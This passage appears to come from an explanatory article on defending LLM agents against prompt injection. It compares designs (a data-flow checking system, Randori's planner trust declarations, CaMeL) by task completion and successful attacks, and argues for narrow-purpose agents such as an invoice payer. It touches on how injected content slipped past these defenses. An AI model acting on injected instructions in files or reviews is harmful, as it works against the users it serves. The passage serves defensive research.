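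Some researchers have tried to keep the protection with less rigid designs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that lets the model work in an ordinary loop but checks every program it writes against rules about where data may go. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, and one attack was counted as successful. That count is doubtful, because the agent booked the right hotel and only quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

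Randori instead lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular value from a file. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. But the declarations also allowed the two successful attacks. When Garby and colleagues removed the option, those attacks failed, but so did some legitimate tasks. With the declarations, anyone who reviews the plan can at least see each exception.

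Other losses may be unavoidable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to be reliably safe, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. An agent that pays invoices is a good candidate because it doesn't need to browse the web or send email, can be limited to paying suppliers the company already knows, and can take the amount from a purchase order. A personal assistant that has to act on whatever arrives in its user's inbox would lose far more usefulness under the same restrictions.
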